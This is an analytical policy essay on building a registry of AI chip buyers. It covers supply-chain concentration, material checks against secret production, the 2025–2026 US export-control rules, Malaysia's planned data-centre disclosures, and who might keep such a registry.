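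Some materials are much more useful than others for detecting secret chip production. Epoch found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced logic wafers. If a designer secretly made a batch equal to 5 per cent of these companies' AI chips, the batch would use about 0.6 per cent of the advanced wafers, which could easily go unnoticed among those used for phone processors. It would also use at least 4.5 per cent of the packaging, and nearly all the rest of the packaging goes into AI chips.

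Wafers may soon become a better check on a registry. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were moving chips to N3, one of TSMC's newest processes. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips could take 86 per cent of N3 capacity by 2027.

The memory check also helps because the memory comes from companies other than TSMC, mostly in South Korea, that keep separate accounts. TSMC makes most of the wafers and does much of the packaging, so it could make a false wafer report match a false packaging report. To hide a batch from all the checks, it would also need a memory maker's help or a secret supply of memory stacks.

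Timing complicates the comparison. According to Epoch, the processor is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A company building up stock for a new model will also take in far more material than went into the chips it sells. Officials would have to compare each batch of chips with the materials used to make it, or keep a running account over a year or more.

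It also matters a lot who does the counting. Epoch AI estimates packaging supply for 2025 at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. That range is wider than the hidden batch in the example, so an outsider could not have found the batch, though an official with the plant's own records might. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its tables put any supply it can't match to a known designer in a row labelled "Other". An official searching for undeclared chips would be trying to account for the same remainder, but with delivery notes instead of analysts' estimates.

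Even then, a small percentage is a large number of chips. One per cent of the new compute in the last quarter of 2025 was about 45,000 H100 equivalents, enough for four clusters of 10,000 H100s. The check is a good way to show that nobody has built a large secret supply, but it can't find 2,400 chips that a buyer took to the wrong country, because those chips were properly made, packaged and sold.

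### Cutting off supply

Most of a registry's penalties would be weak if a buyer could go to another seller. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American and all use TSMC, so a ban they applied together would cut a buyer off from about 97 per cent of the new compute in the table. The other 3 per cent comes from Huawei, which has few spare chips to export while demand in China is so high.

AI computing capacity is also growing so fast that even a temporary ban would sharply reduce a buyer's share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a cloud company that held 1 per cent of it and could buy nothing for two years would end up with about 0.1 per cent, because the total would have grown nearly 11 times (3.3²).

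A shortage makes it cheaper for the seller to carry out the threat to refuse a customer. If Nvidia turns one away while others are waiting, it can sell the same chips to someone else, whereas in a glut it would lose the sale. Advanced packaging was scarce in 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of packaging capacity for the year, more than Epoch's estimate of world supply in 2025.

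The threat of a supply cutoff works best against mid-sized cloud companies that plan to buy every new generation of chips, and is much less credible against hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners cites Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. A government would be reluctant to order Nvidia to stop supplying one of them over a late report, and Google could turn to its own chips.

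The threat is also weak against smugglers. A shell company like the one in Malaysia has no future orders to lose, and its owner can register another company under a new name. Cutting off the reseller that supplied it would be more effective, because resellers have a business to protect.

### Records that already exist

Designers and server makers already know a lot about their sales. Fortune (2025) reported that two customers, identified in Nvidia's quarterly filing only as A and B, accounted for 23 and 16 per cent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. A year earlier the two largest had accounted for 14 and 11 per cent. Nvidia knows the customers' names, and a registry could have asked for them the same day.

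Outsiders do much worse without such records. Even careful estimates with published methods have missed by hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch's model of Nvidia's sales, which divides revenue by estimated prices, gave 2.54 million chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, through October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million, excluding China. The gap of 460,000 is more than three times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* corrected its total for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after the researchers started using volumes that Amazon had disclosed.

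The existing records are best for the first sale. Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. An entry for a direct customer might represent a company that will keep every chip, or a server maker with a hundred customers of its own. To find out which, the registry's operator needs that customer's sales invoices. Each further step involves more firms, many of them small and with poor records.

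Invoices also miss chips that a company makes for itself, such as Google's TPUs, because there is no ordinary sale to record. Broadcom's bills to Google show how many chips arrived, but only Google knows which data centre they went to. A registry that recorded only sales would therefore miss about a fifth of new compute.

### Few governments

The companies that matter most are in a few countries. The United States could, on its own, require the four American designers to report. Taiwan has authority over TSMC, South Korea over two of the three big memory makers, and the Netherlands over ASML. Together, these four governments could count nearly all new AI chips outside China.

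That is an unusually short list of governments for an international scheme, but each government has a lot of power over the scheme. If Taiwan declined to take part, no other foundry's records could replace TSMC's. A registry that depends mainly on the US government would also be vulnerable to changes in US policy, like those on chip exports in early 2026.

The number of governments needed also depends on how far the registry tracks the chips. Counting chips at the factory requires four governments. Recording resales requires either the cooperation of every country where a buyer might resell or a US rule that applies abroad, which Cheng expected allies to resent. An agreement between rival states to limit training would have to include China, which can make its own chips.

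### Who buys the chips, and where the risk lies

Ownership is also concentrated. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs.

Nvidia's sales have since become less concentrated. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, or 56 per cent. The growth rates in the same article imply that their share was about 69 per cent a year earlier. Sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion. If a fifth of that went on networking equipment,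 the rest would buy almost 900,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in three months, at Epoch's price of $43,000 each.

Nvidia's figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Suppose Nvidia still supplied 65.5 per cent of new compute in late 2026, and Google and Amazon supplied 26.5 per cent and kept all of it. Ignoring AMD, the hyperscalers' share of new compute would be about 0.655 × 56 + 26.5 ≈ 63 per cent. The same calculation for the year before gives about 71 per cent. If this is roughly right, hyperscalers still take most new chips, but a registry has more buyers to deal with every quarter.

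A registry could get reports on nearly two-thirds of new compute from five buyers. This is a good start for a government that wants to know who could train the largest models, though it leaves out those who rent compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the use of fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million ever sold. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, separately estimates who uses compute.

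The same five reports would do very little to detect smuggling. Hyperscalers have auditors, permanent sites and a lot to lose, so a smuggler will probably buy from someone else. Epoch's data imply that Nvidia sold about 2.9 million H100s, H200s and B200s in 2024. If its largest customers bought half of these and none of those were smuggled, but 140,000 of the rest were, then about one in ten of the chips sold to smaller buyers ended up in China. If only 10,000 were smuggled, the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range, the share would be less than one in a hundred.

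Describing a registry's coverage as a percentage of compute could be misleading. Going from 90 to 99 per cent might take only a few more reports from chip designers, while most of the risk remained in transactions too small to affect the percentage. For diversion, a better measure would be the share of sales to small and new buyers for which the registry records the final owner.

### A seller with a reason to sell

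A dominant seller makes a regulator's job easier only if it cooperates. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, so it has little commercial reason to find out that a customer is a front. The customers a registry would burden most, those other than hyperscalers, are also the ones whose orders are growing fastest. In the October 2026 quarter, sales to them rose 195 per cent from a year earlier, compared with 71 per cent for hyperscalers.

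Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion of supply and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Of that, $203 billion is due in the next fiscal year. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia loses little by turning away a buyer it has doubts about. If demand fell, it would have to find customers for the chips it had already committed to make, and would have more reason to resist a rule that delayed sales or deterred buyers.

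Having one dominant seller also makes its reports harder to check. When ten firms sell similar products in similar countries, a regulator can notice that one reports far fewer resellers than the others. No other company sells on Nvidia's scale, so the regulator has no similar reports to compare with Nvidia's. The material checks help verify the number of chips, but the regulator would rely heavily on Nvidia to identify buyers until the buyers filed their own reports.

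On the other hand, a large listed company is much easier to punish than a broker with a rented office, because it can't close down and reopen under another name. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in that quarter, so a fine would have to be very large to matter. I expect a legal duty with regular audits to work better than a voluntary scheme.

### Will the concentration last?

Nvidia and AMD together supplied about 68 per cent of AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and about 70 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Epoch's figures, which include chips that Google and Amazon made for themselves. The figure of over 95 per cent often quoted in 2024 is out of date, and it only makes sense for chips that companies offered for sale.

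The index also shows that the market has not spread out among many firms. It rose from about 4,250 in early 2024, or about 4,500 after a rough allowance for Epoch's later correction to Amazon, to about 4,800 in late 2025. Competition has increased in that Google has become a serious second supplier, with its share rising from 13 to 22 per cent over that period. AMD's share slipped from 6 to 5 per cent, although it sold about four times as much compute.

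The chip supply was still changing in 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis described a huge increase in TPU shipments, partly to meet demand from Anthropic and other outside customers, and expected production of Amazon's Trainium3 to begin early in the year. According to The Primer Desk, Google's parent, Alphabet, now lists revenue from selling TPU systems in a quarterly filing, and most of the revenue from signed agreements is due in 2027. Digital Applied (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that Amazon was considering selling Trainium chips directly to other companies' data centres but had not signed any deals.

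Google's move to selling its TPUs to outside buyers may matter more for a registry than the market shares. As long as Google keeps its TPUs in its own buildings, one yearly statement from Google can cover them all. Once it sells them, the registry has to track their first sales, resales and losses, as it does for Nvidia's chips. It also has to record buyers who have never bought an AI chip from Google before.

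More competition among designers would increase the number of reporting firms only slowly. If Nvidia's share fell to 40 per cent, with Google at 25, Amazon at 15, AMD at 10, Huawei at 5, and five newcomers at 1 per cent each, the HHI would fall by almost half, to about 2,600. But four designers would still cover 90 per cent of new compute, and nine would cover 99. A fall in the HHI is therefore not much of a warning that a registry will become harder to run, because the index reacts strongly to the size of the leader, while a registry depends mainly on the number of firms.

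The number of small designers could be a bigger problem. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies that make AI processors and expects only about 25 to survive until 2030. Most sell very little, so a registry could exempt those below a sales threshold, as long as someone would notice if one began to grow.

The concentration argument is most likely to fail in China. The 1.65 million chips from Chinese companies were slower than Nvidia's best, but they had taken more than 40 per cent of the Chinese market from foreign suppliers. Chinese designers don't have to report to the US government, which can't easily threaten to cut off their supply because it has already restricted it. If their output keeps growing, there may eventually be two concentrated supply chains, and each government would find it hard to check the other's chips even though it could easily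 count its own.

### A registry anchored at the foundry

A registry that started with foundries would depend less on how many designers there are. It would record a new designer at its first wafer order, before it had sold any chips. A US rule already makes foundries report on some of their customers. TSMC made the chips for all four American designers in the table, so its reports alone could have covered about 97 per cent of the new compute in late 2025. In the imagined market above, its reports could cover the four designers' combined 90 per cent share if they kept using TSMC, plus the chips of any newcomers that used it.

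TSMC would need a way to tell AI chips from other products. It could ask the designer for the chip's TPP and check the answer against the size of the processor and the packaging order, since few phone chips come with several stacks of HBM. Some unusual AI chips use no HBM, so TSMC could not rely on memory alone.

A foundry can supply only the first registry entry for each chip. It may know only that Broadcom ordered the chips, and it has no reason to know who bought them two years later. A foundry registry would therefore be most useful for producing a complete chip count for an international agreement, and least useful against smuggling.

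A registry would be harder to run if advanced production spread to other companies, though ten more designers using TSMC would make little difference. Samsung and Intel both want to make AI chips for outside customers, and Wccftech has reported that Google will use Intel's packaging for its next generation of TPUs. Two or three more foundries would be easy to add if they were in participating countries. But Beijing would decide what a Chinese foundry reported, and one large foundry outside the agreement could make it impossible to tell from the registry how many AI chips exist.

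## How much of a registry does US law already create?

No US law creates a chip buyer registry, but since 19 November 2026 some sellers have had to send BIS a monthly list of the AI chips they deliver and the companies that receive them. This requirement applies only when the recipient is American-owned and the chips are going to one of five countries. Under other US rules, officials learn who designed a chip or which companies will rent it, but each rule also covers only certain places or customers. A company that buys 10,000 chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't have to report anything under any of these rules.

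The requirement for monthly reports comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. Such a rule takes effect at once, and the agency may revise it after collecting comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

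Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign that parts of the government had disagreed about issuing it at all. The details could well change again. Because of a presidential order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it controls the same kinds of chip.

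### A licence for five countries

Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send AI chips to China or to a Chinese-owned company in any country. In practice, they did not need one to send chips to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, which is why the smugglers in the earlier case set up a Malaysian company. The new rule requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

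The requirement also covers chips re-exported to these countries from elsewhere and chips transferred within them. BIS decides each application individually. It will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls.

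An exporter does not need a licence if the recipient or end user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. An exporter that uses this exemption must report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month, so reports on deliveries made in December 2026 are due by 4 January 2027.

The next table shows what a report might contain if a Taiwanese server maker delivered the 10,000 H100s from the earlier example to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia. It uses the fields that Greenberg Traurig lists.

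| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Each party and its role | Server maker (exporter); Malaysian subsidiary (recipient and end user) |
| Parent companies | Headquarters of each parent; the American cloud company as ultimate parent |
| Ultimate destination | Malaysia |
| Any other end users | None |
| Product | Export control code, product name and the maker's stock code |
| TPP | 15,832 for each chip |
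| Quantity | 1,250 servers, each with eight H100s |
| Date | 14 December 2026 |

This is close to the sale entry a registry would need. An official can add up deliveries to every subsidiary of one parent, whoever sold the chips. A group that split its purchases among four sellers would no longer escape notice if all the deliveries went to these five countries.

The report is weaker in other ways. Only the seller files it, so the seller could make a false entry without the buyer's agreement. "Ultimate destination" may mean only the country, which would leave BIS without the data centre's address. The fields cover parent companies, not beneficial owners, so if someone in China owned an American company through an American nominee, the report could show only an American parent.

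The reports' bigger limitation is that they cover the buyers least likely to smuggle. Sales to a Malaysian-owned cloud company or a newly formed broker go through licensing instead. BIS learns about these buyers from licence applications, but an application shows only what the exporter plans to ship. If BIS licenses 5,000 chips and the exporter ships 2,000, the licence file alone will not show the difference.

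The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could fix this fairly easily by making reports a condition of the new licences, as Fist and Grunewald suggested in 2023. It could ask for serial numbers, the address of the site and notice of any resale. For American-owned recipients, BIS would probably have to amend the rule, since the exemption requires only the fields in the table. BIS has posted instructions for these exemption filings on its website and warns that they may change.

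### Who rents the chips

The second part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States. It concerns companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which the rest of this section calls "restricted companies". The embargo list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA.

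An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count together. The limit also applies to indirect access, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer in an unrestricted country that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

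The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H100s and rents them all to Japanese firms. A year later it rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips haven't moved, but US regulators treat the new use as a transfer, and the data centre has to get a licence for it. The exporter must warn the buyer of this at the time of sale, as the National Law Review explains.

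Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what it "knows", which under US export law includes what it had reason to know. Under the new rule, an exporter also has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the data centre can't or won't give enough information. Under Holland & Knight's reading, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use and therefore needs a licence. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) call this a "red flag", a warning sign the exporter must resolve before it goes ahead.

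The difference could matter to a data centre whose contracts forbid it to name its customers. If the refusal is only a red flag, an independent auditor might be able to resolve it by checking the customer list and certifying that it includes no restricted companies. A presumption of knowledge leaves less room for such a solution. In both cases, the exporter can't simply ship the chips and claim ignorance. This weakens the incentive to know as little as possible, which Grunewald and Fist criticised.

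Most of the information still stays with the exporter. Three companies that sell to the same data centre might each have a different answer on file about its customers, and BIS would have to ask for all three files to notice the discrepancy. Nobody adds up a customer's rentals across providers either. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, staying below the limit at each one, and use 7,000 in total. The ten sites would make a poor training cluster, but they could run a finished model for a very large number of users.

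### A one-time count of existing customers

BIS will receive some information directly from data centres. A data centre that already provided what the rule calls a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future exports. The applications could give BIS its first official list of large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, including sites that received their chips years ago.

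It is hard to guess how complete that list will be. A&O Shearman notes that the rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though the 12 million TPP limit is a natural reading. A more serious difficulty is that applying might mean admitting a past violation. BIS now argues that its older controls always covered chips supplied on behalf of a restricted company, including chips for a data centre where one such company remotely used more than half the compute. It advises anyone who broke the older controls, on this reading, to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about these past deals contestable. An operator in that position has to weigh a possible loss of future supply against giving BIS evidence for a case against it, and some will probably end the contract quietly instead.

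The rule also exempts compute that a data centre provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The exemption requires a filing with BIS, so it too adds to the agency's records. It does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. A restricted company that rented chips for recommendations and then ran a chatbot on some of them would lose the exemption, but only the company and perhaps its provider would know.

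The whole data-centre control may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale says BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providers of computing capacity, because they sent customers no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers from Congress to regulate such services. A court might agree with BIS's earlier advice. The monthly reports seem less open to challenge, since they concern deliveries of physical chips, which export law has always covered.

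### What foundries report

A foundry that receives a design and an order for wafers may have no way of knowing whether the finished chips will go into phones or into a data centre in China. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* gave foundries and packaging plants a procedure for deciding which.

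A logic chip made with an advanced process is presumed to be a controlled AI chip for data centres. Unless the foundry can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence for any shipment that the AI chip controls cover. The rule offered three ways to overcome it (Federal Register, 2026). The chip's designer may be on a list of approved designers, which requires applying to BIS and being approved by a government committee. An approved packaging company may vouch for the finished chip's characteristics. Or the designer may be "authorised", which means that it meets set criteria without individual approval. Holland & Knight reports that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States can qualify as authorised, and that Israeli companies can't.

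Foundries have to report to BIS when they make such chips for authorised designers, but not when they make them for approved designers. CustomsMobile's *Part 743—Special Reporting and Notification* lists a separate section of the export regulations for this duty. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to watch companies that BIS has not yet examined. It suits a registry poorly, because the largest and best-known designers, which account for most of the chips, are the obvious candidates for approval. TSMC's figures for Nvidia would matter far more to a foundry-based registry than its figures for a start-up.

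The November 2026 rule tightened the procedure. A foundry can no longer rely on assurances about the finished chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country covered by the older chip controls, or one of the five newly controlled countries. In those cases, the designer itself must generally be approved or authorised. Foundries and packaging plants also need a licence to ship certain advanced AI chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised, which may be hard on some new designers. This is useful for a registry because BIS should learn of almost any new designer of AI chips before its first chips leave the factory, although it will not learn who buys them.

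### Sales to China

The US government knows more about chip buyers it distrusts, such as those in China, than about other buyers. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Each sale still needs a licence, and the exporter has to arrange independent laboratory tests and show that the buyer checks its own customers.

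According to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also include in the application a list for BIS of intended remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. No other US rule in force so directly requires an exporter to name cloud customers. But the list covers only intended users, and a cloud provider's customers change every week, so it would soon be out of date unless the licence required new lists.

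The same rule limits an exporter's shipments of a chip to China to half of what it supplies to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 100,000 to China. To apply the limit, BIS needs a figure for domestic sales, which it otherwise has no regular way of getting. That figure is a total for each product, with no buyers' names, but an auditor could use it to check a later list of domestic buyers. If the buyers on the list accounted for only 150,000 H200s, the other 50,000 would need an explanation.

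The November rule kept this arrangement. A&O Shearman reports that BIS will continue to review applications case by case for certain lower-performance chips bound for China, and will apply a presumption of denial to the rest.

### Wider plans

Washington has come closer to a registry than this, but none of the wider plans had taken full effect by the autumn of 2026.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report very large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The reports would have shown who held compute inside the United States, which can't be learned from the export rules. But they would have covered only the very largest sites, because the threshold was at least 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

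The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same month, would have required a licence to export AI chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for small amounts, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Applying that limit would have required something like a running total of each recipient's purchases from all sellers.

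Under the rule, large data-centre companies could have applied for a general authorisation that required them to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. To prove that share, a company would have had to count all its controlled chips, so the rule would have produced yearly or half-yearly statements of worldwide holdings, including domestic ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have required 60 days' notice before an authorised company moved chips between countries. That is stricter than most registry proposals, in which the owner reports a move afterwards. But BIS never enforced the rule. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed it from the regulations.

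In March 2026 the government returned to the idea of worldwide licensing with a tiered draft plan, then withdrew it. If it had adopted the plan, BIS would have had a file on almost every large foreign buyer. November's five-country licence covers a small part of what the plan would have covered.

The Chip Security Act would come closest to creating a registry in law. Most discussion of the bill is about location verification, but the version introduced in May 2025 would also let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current end user of each, and require exporters to supply the information. The secretary would not have to keep this record, and it would cover only exports, like the registry that CNAS proposed in 2023. The bill had not become law by June 2026. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it, alone or as part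 of a larger measure such as the annual defence bill, before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### One order in three countries

What BIS learns about an order depends almost entirely on where the chips go and who owns the buyer. If the American cloud company in the earlier example orders its 10,000 H100s for a site in Texas, BIS receives no information about the order because nothing is exported.

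If the site is in Germany, the exporter needs no licence because the rule exempts close allies, but it has to ask the data centre about its customers and keep a record of the answer. If the site is in Malaysia, BIS gets a monthly report with the buyer's name and the number of chips. If a Malaysian company places the same order for the same site, BIS gets a licence application and can refuse it.

Two years later the first owner sells 3,000 of the chips. BIS again receives no report of a sale within Texas. In Malaysia, a sale to another American-owned company requires a monthly report from the seller, and a sale to a Malaysian company requires a licence. But a sale to a German firm that takes the chips to Germany apparently requires neither, so BIS's reports would still add up to 10,000 chips in Malaysia. An inspector who found only 7,000 there could not tell whether the other 3,000 were in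 Germany or China.

The next table compares the US measures with a full registry. "Flows" are deliveries over a period, and "stocks" are the chips an owner holds on a given date.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Flows or stocks | Serial numbers | Domestic sales | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports (2026) | American-owned recipients in five countries | Flows | No | No | Yes, if the chips stay in the five countries |
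| Five-country licence (2026) | Other recipients in those countries | Planned flows | Only if BIS makes it a condition | No | Yes, through a new licence |
| Data-centre control (2026) | Foreign sites that serve restricted companies above 12 million TPP | Some stocks, through applications | No | No | Yes, if the new use is restricted |
| Foundry reports (2025) | Chips made for authorised designers | Flows from the factory | No | No | No |
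| H200-class sales (2026) | Buyers in China and their intended remote users | Planned flows | No | One total for each product | Yes, through a new licence |
| Executive order (2023, revoked) | Owners of very large clusters | Stocks | No | Yes, once in a large cluster | Only if it created another large cluster |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, rescinded) | Foreign recipients and authorised data-centre companies | Both | No | Only within company totals | In part, with notice of some moves |
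| Chip Security Act (bill, as introduced) | Exported chips | Stocks | Probably, to track each chip | No | Yes, through the current end user |
| Full registry | All owners above a set limit | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The measures in force in late 2026 fit a government worried mainly about China. They are strictest where BIS thinks smuggling is most likely, and they don't cover most American and allied buyers. That is a reasonable place to start for detecting diversion, although a smuggler can respond by setting up a company in a sixth country until the Secretary of Commerce adds that country to the list.

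They do little to show who could train the largest models. US authorities still don't learn who buys AI chips inside the United States, or who owns the chips that sellers delivered to the five countries before November 2026. The authorities receive no routine notice when an owner loses or scraps chips. An official who wanted to know how many H100s one American company owned worldwide would still have to ask the company.

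## Who should keep the registry, and who should see it?

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips into Malaysia. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The US government wanted Malaysia's help keeping the chips out of China. Only the Malaysian authorities could search the buildings where the chips were, but Nvidia and its server makers had the customers' names, and BIS probably had only some of them.

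The seller creates the records of a sale, but the chips often end up under another country's laws, so any registry keeper will need help either to get the records or to check the site where the chips are.

### What Malaysia knew, and what it plans to collect

Malaysia already had data on how much power its data centres use. Choy (2026), in *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*, reported that they were drawing 1,102 megawatts in April 2026, out of an approved 2,050. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, 1,102 megawatts could power about 850,000 of them. But power data doesn't show how much of the power goes to AI chips, or whose chips they are.

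Malaysia also required permits for AI chips, but only when they left the country or passed through it. This requirement almost certainly began in July 2025. The Jakarta Post's version of an article from the Malaysian newspaper The Star dates it to "July last year", and a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) also says that Malaysia imposed its controls the year before. The Straits Times' version of the Star article, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), gives July 2026 instead.

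The permit requirement had been in force for about sixteen months when Johari asked for the list. Permit records could not have provided it, because importers who keep the chips in Malaysia don't need a permit and smugglers are unlikely to apply for one.

On 12 November, Johari announced plans to legally require data centres to disclose more. AsiaOne reported that applicants would have to name a site's operator and location and say how many GPUs they were bringing in. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) also includes electricity use among the required disclosures, and notes that 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects were already operating. Later that month, Johari limited the requirement to GPUs subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

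The limit spares data centres some paperwork, and the register would still cover enough chips to detect diversion to China. But the limit lets US officials decide what a Malaysian register covers. The register would also leave out large numbers of weaker chips, so it could not show how much compute each company in Malaysia has.

The bigger weakness is that many data centre operators don't know the answers. A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that such operators may have little idea who ends up using the chips, and that most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The shell company in the earlier smuggling case was a tenant of this kind. Johari described tenants who had imported GPUs and later re-exported them, although he said six days later that he had seen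 no documents proving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. A disclosure law would work better if it also required tenants to report and asked for chip models and serial numbers. Tom's Hardware noted that the minister had not said whether it would.

### What a buyer list would add

Suppose a US list shows that sellers delivered 10,000 H100s to a company in Malaysia, but the data centre declares only 7,000 to the Malaysian government. An official with both figures can see that 3,000 chips need explaining, while either record alone would look complete. To make this comparison, the two governments would only need to share totals for each company and site, rather than their whole databases.

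The United States may not have had a good list to send, because exporters had in practice needed no licence for such sales until 19 November. The first monthly reports on American-owned recipients, covering the last twelve days of November, were due the day Johari spoke. Nvidia and the server makers could have produced a much fuller list from their sales records, but BIS would probably have had to ask them for it.

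Johari said in November that the US should check buyers and tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring in GPUs. He added that US authorities could ask his government to confirm what was on site. But Malaysiakini's report on the same trip said he had received no official guidance about the new US rule and knew only what he had read in the media. A registry split between two countries needs at least a named office in each to answer the other's questions.

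### Five possible keepers

The table compares the main candidates. The ratings are judgements, and a well-written law could improve several of them.

| Keeper | Power to compel reports | Access to the supply chain | Technical staff | Independence from sellers | Trust among rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, under audit | By contract only | Excellent for their own chips | Strong | None | Very low |
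| National export-control agency, such as BIS | Strong for exports, weak for domestic sales | Good | Stretched | Fairly good | Low |
| Regulator where the chips are | Strong over sites and owners | Poor | Often few | Good, but may depend on data-centre investment | Low to moderate |
| Independent non-profit | None of its own | Only what others agree to send | Would have to recruit | Depends on who funds it | Moderate |
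| International body | Through its member states | Good if the chip-making states join | Slow to build up | Good | Highest |

Chip designers could start soonest, because they already have the sales records and engineers who know how to read a chip's identity. They can also set conditions for customers without waiting for a law. For example, according to The Vanguard USA, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 per cent of new business. But a company that buys used chips from one of those partners has no contract with Nvidia and no duty to tell it anything. Someone would also have to combine the designers' separate lists, and that could hardly be Nvidia, because it would then see its competitors' customers.

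A national export agency can combine the lists and punish false reports. BIS has some authority over chips made and sold abroad, but a full American registry would need another legal basis for domestic sales. BIS would also be a strange choice to run the registry under an agreement that included China, since much of its work is keeping chips away from Chinese companies.

A regulator in the country that hosts the chips can do things that BIS can't, such as send an inspector without asking a foreign government or make an operating licence conditional on accurate reports. But the host government may not want to check closely. Data centres made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, and Johari's ministry is responsible for investment as well as trade.

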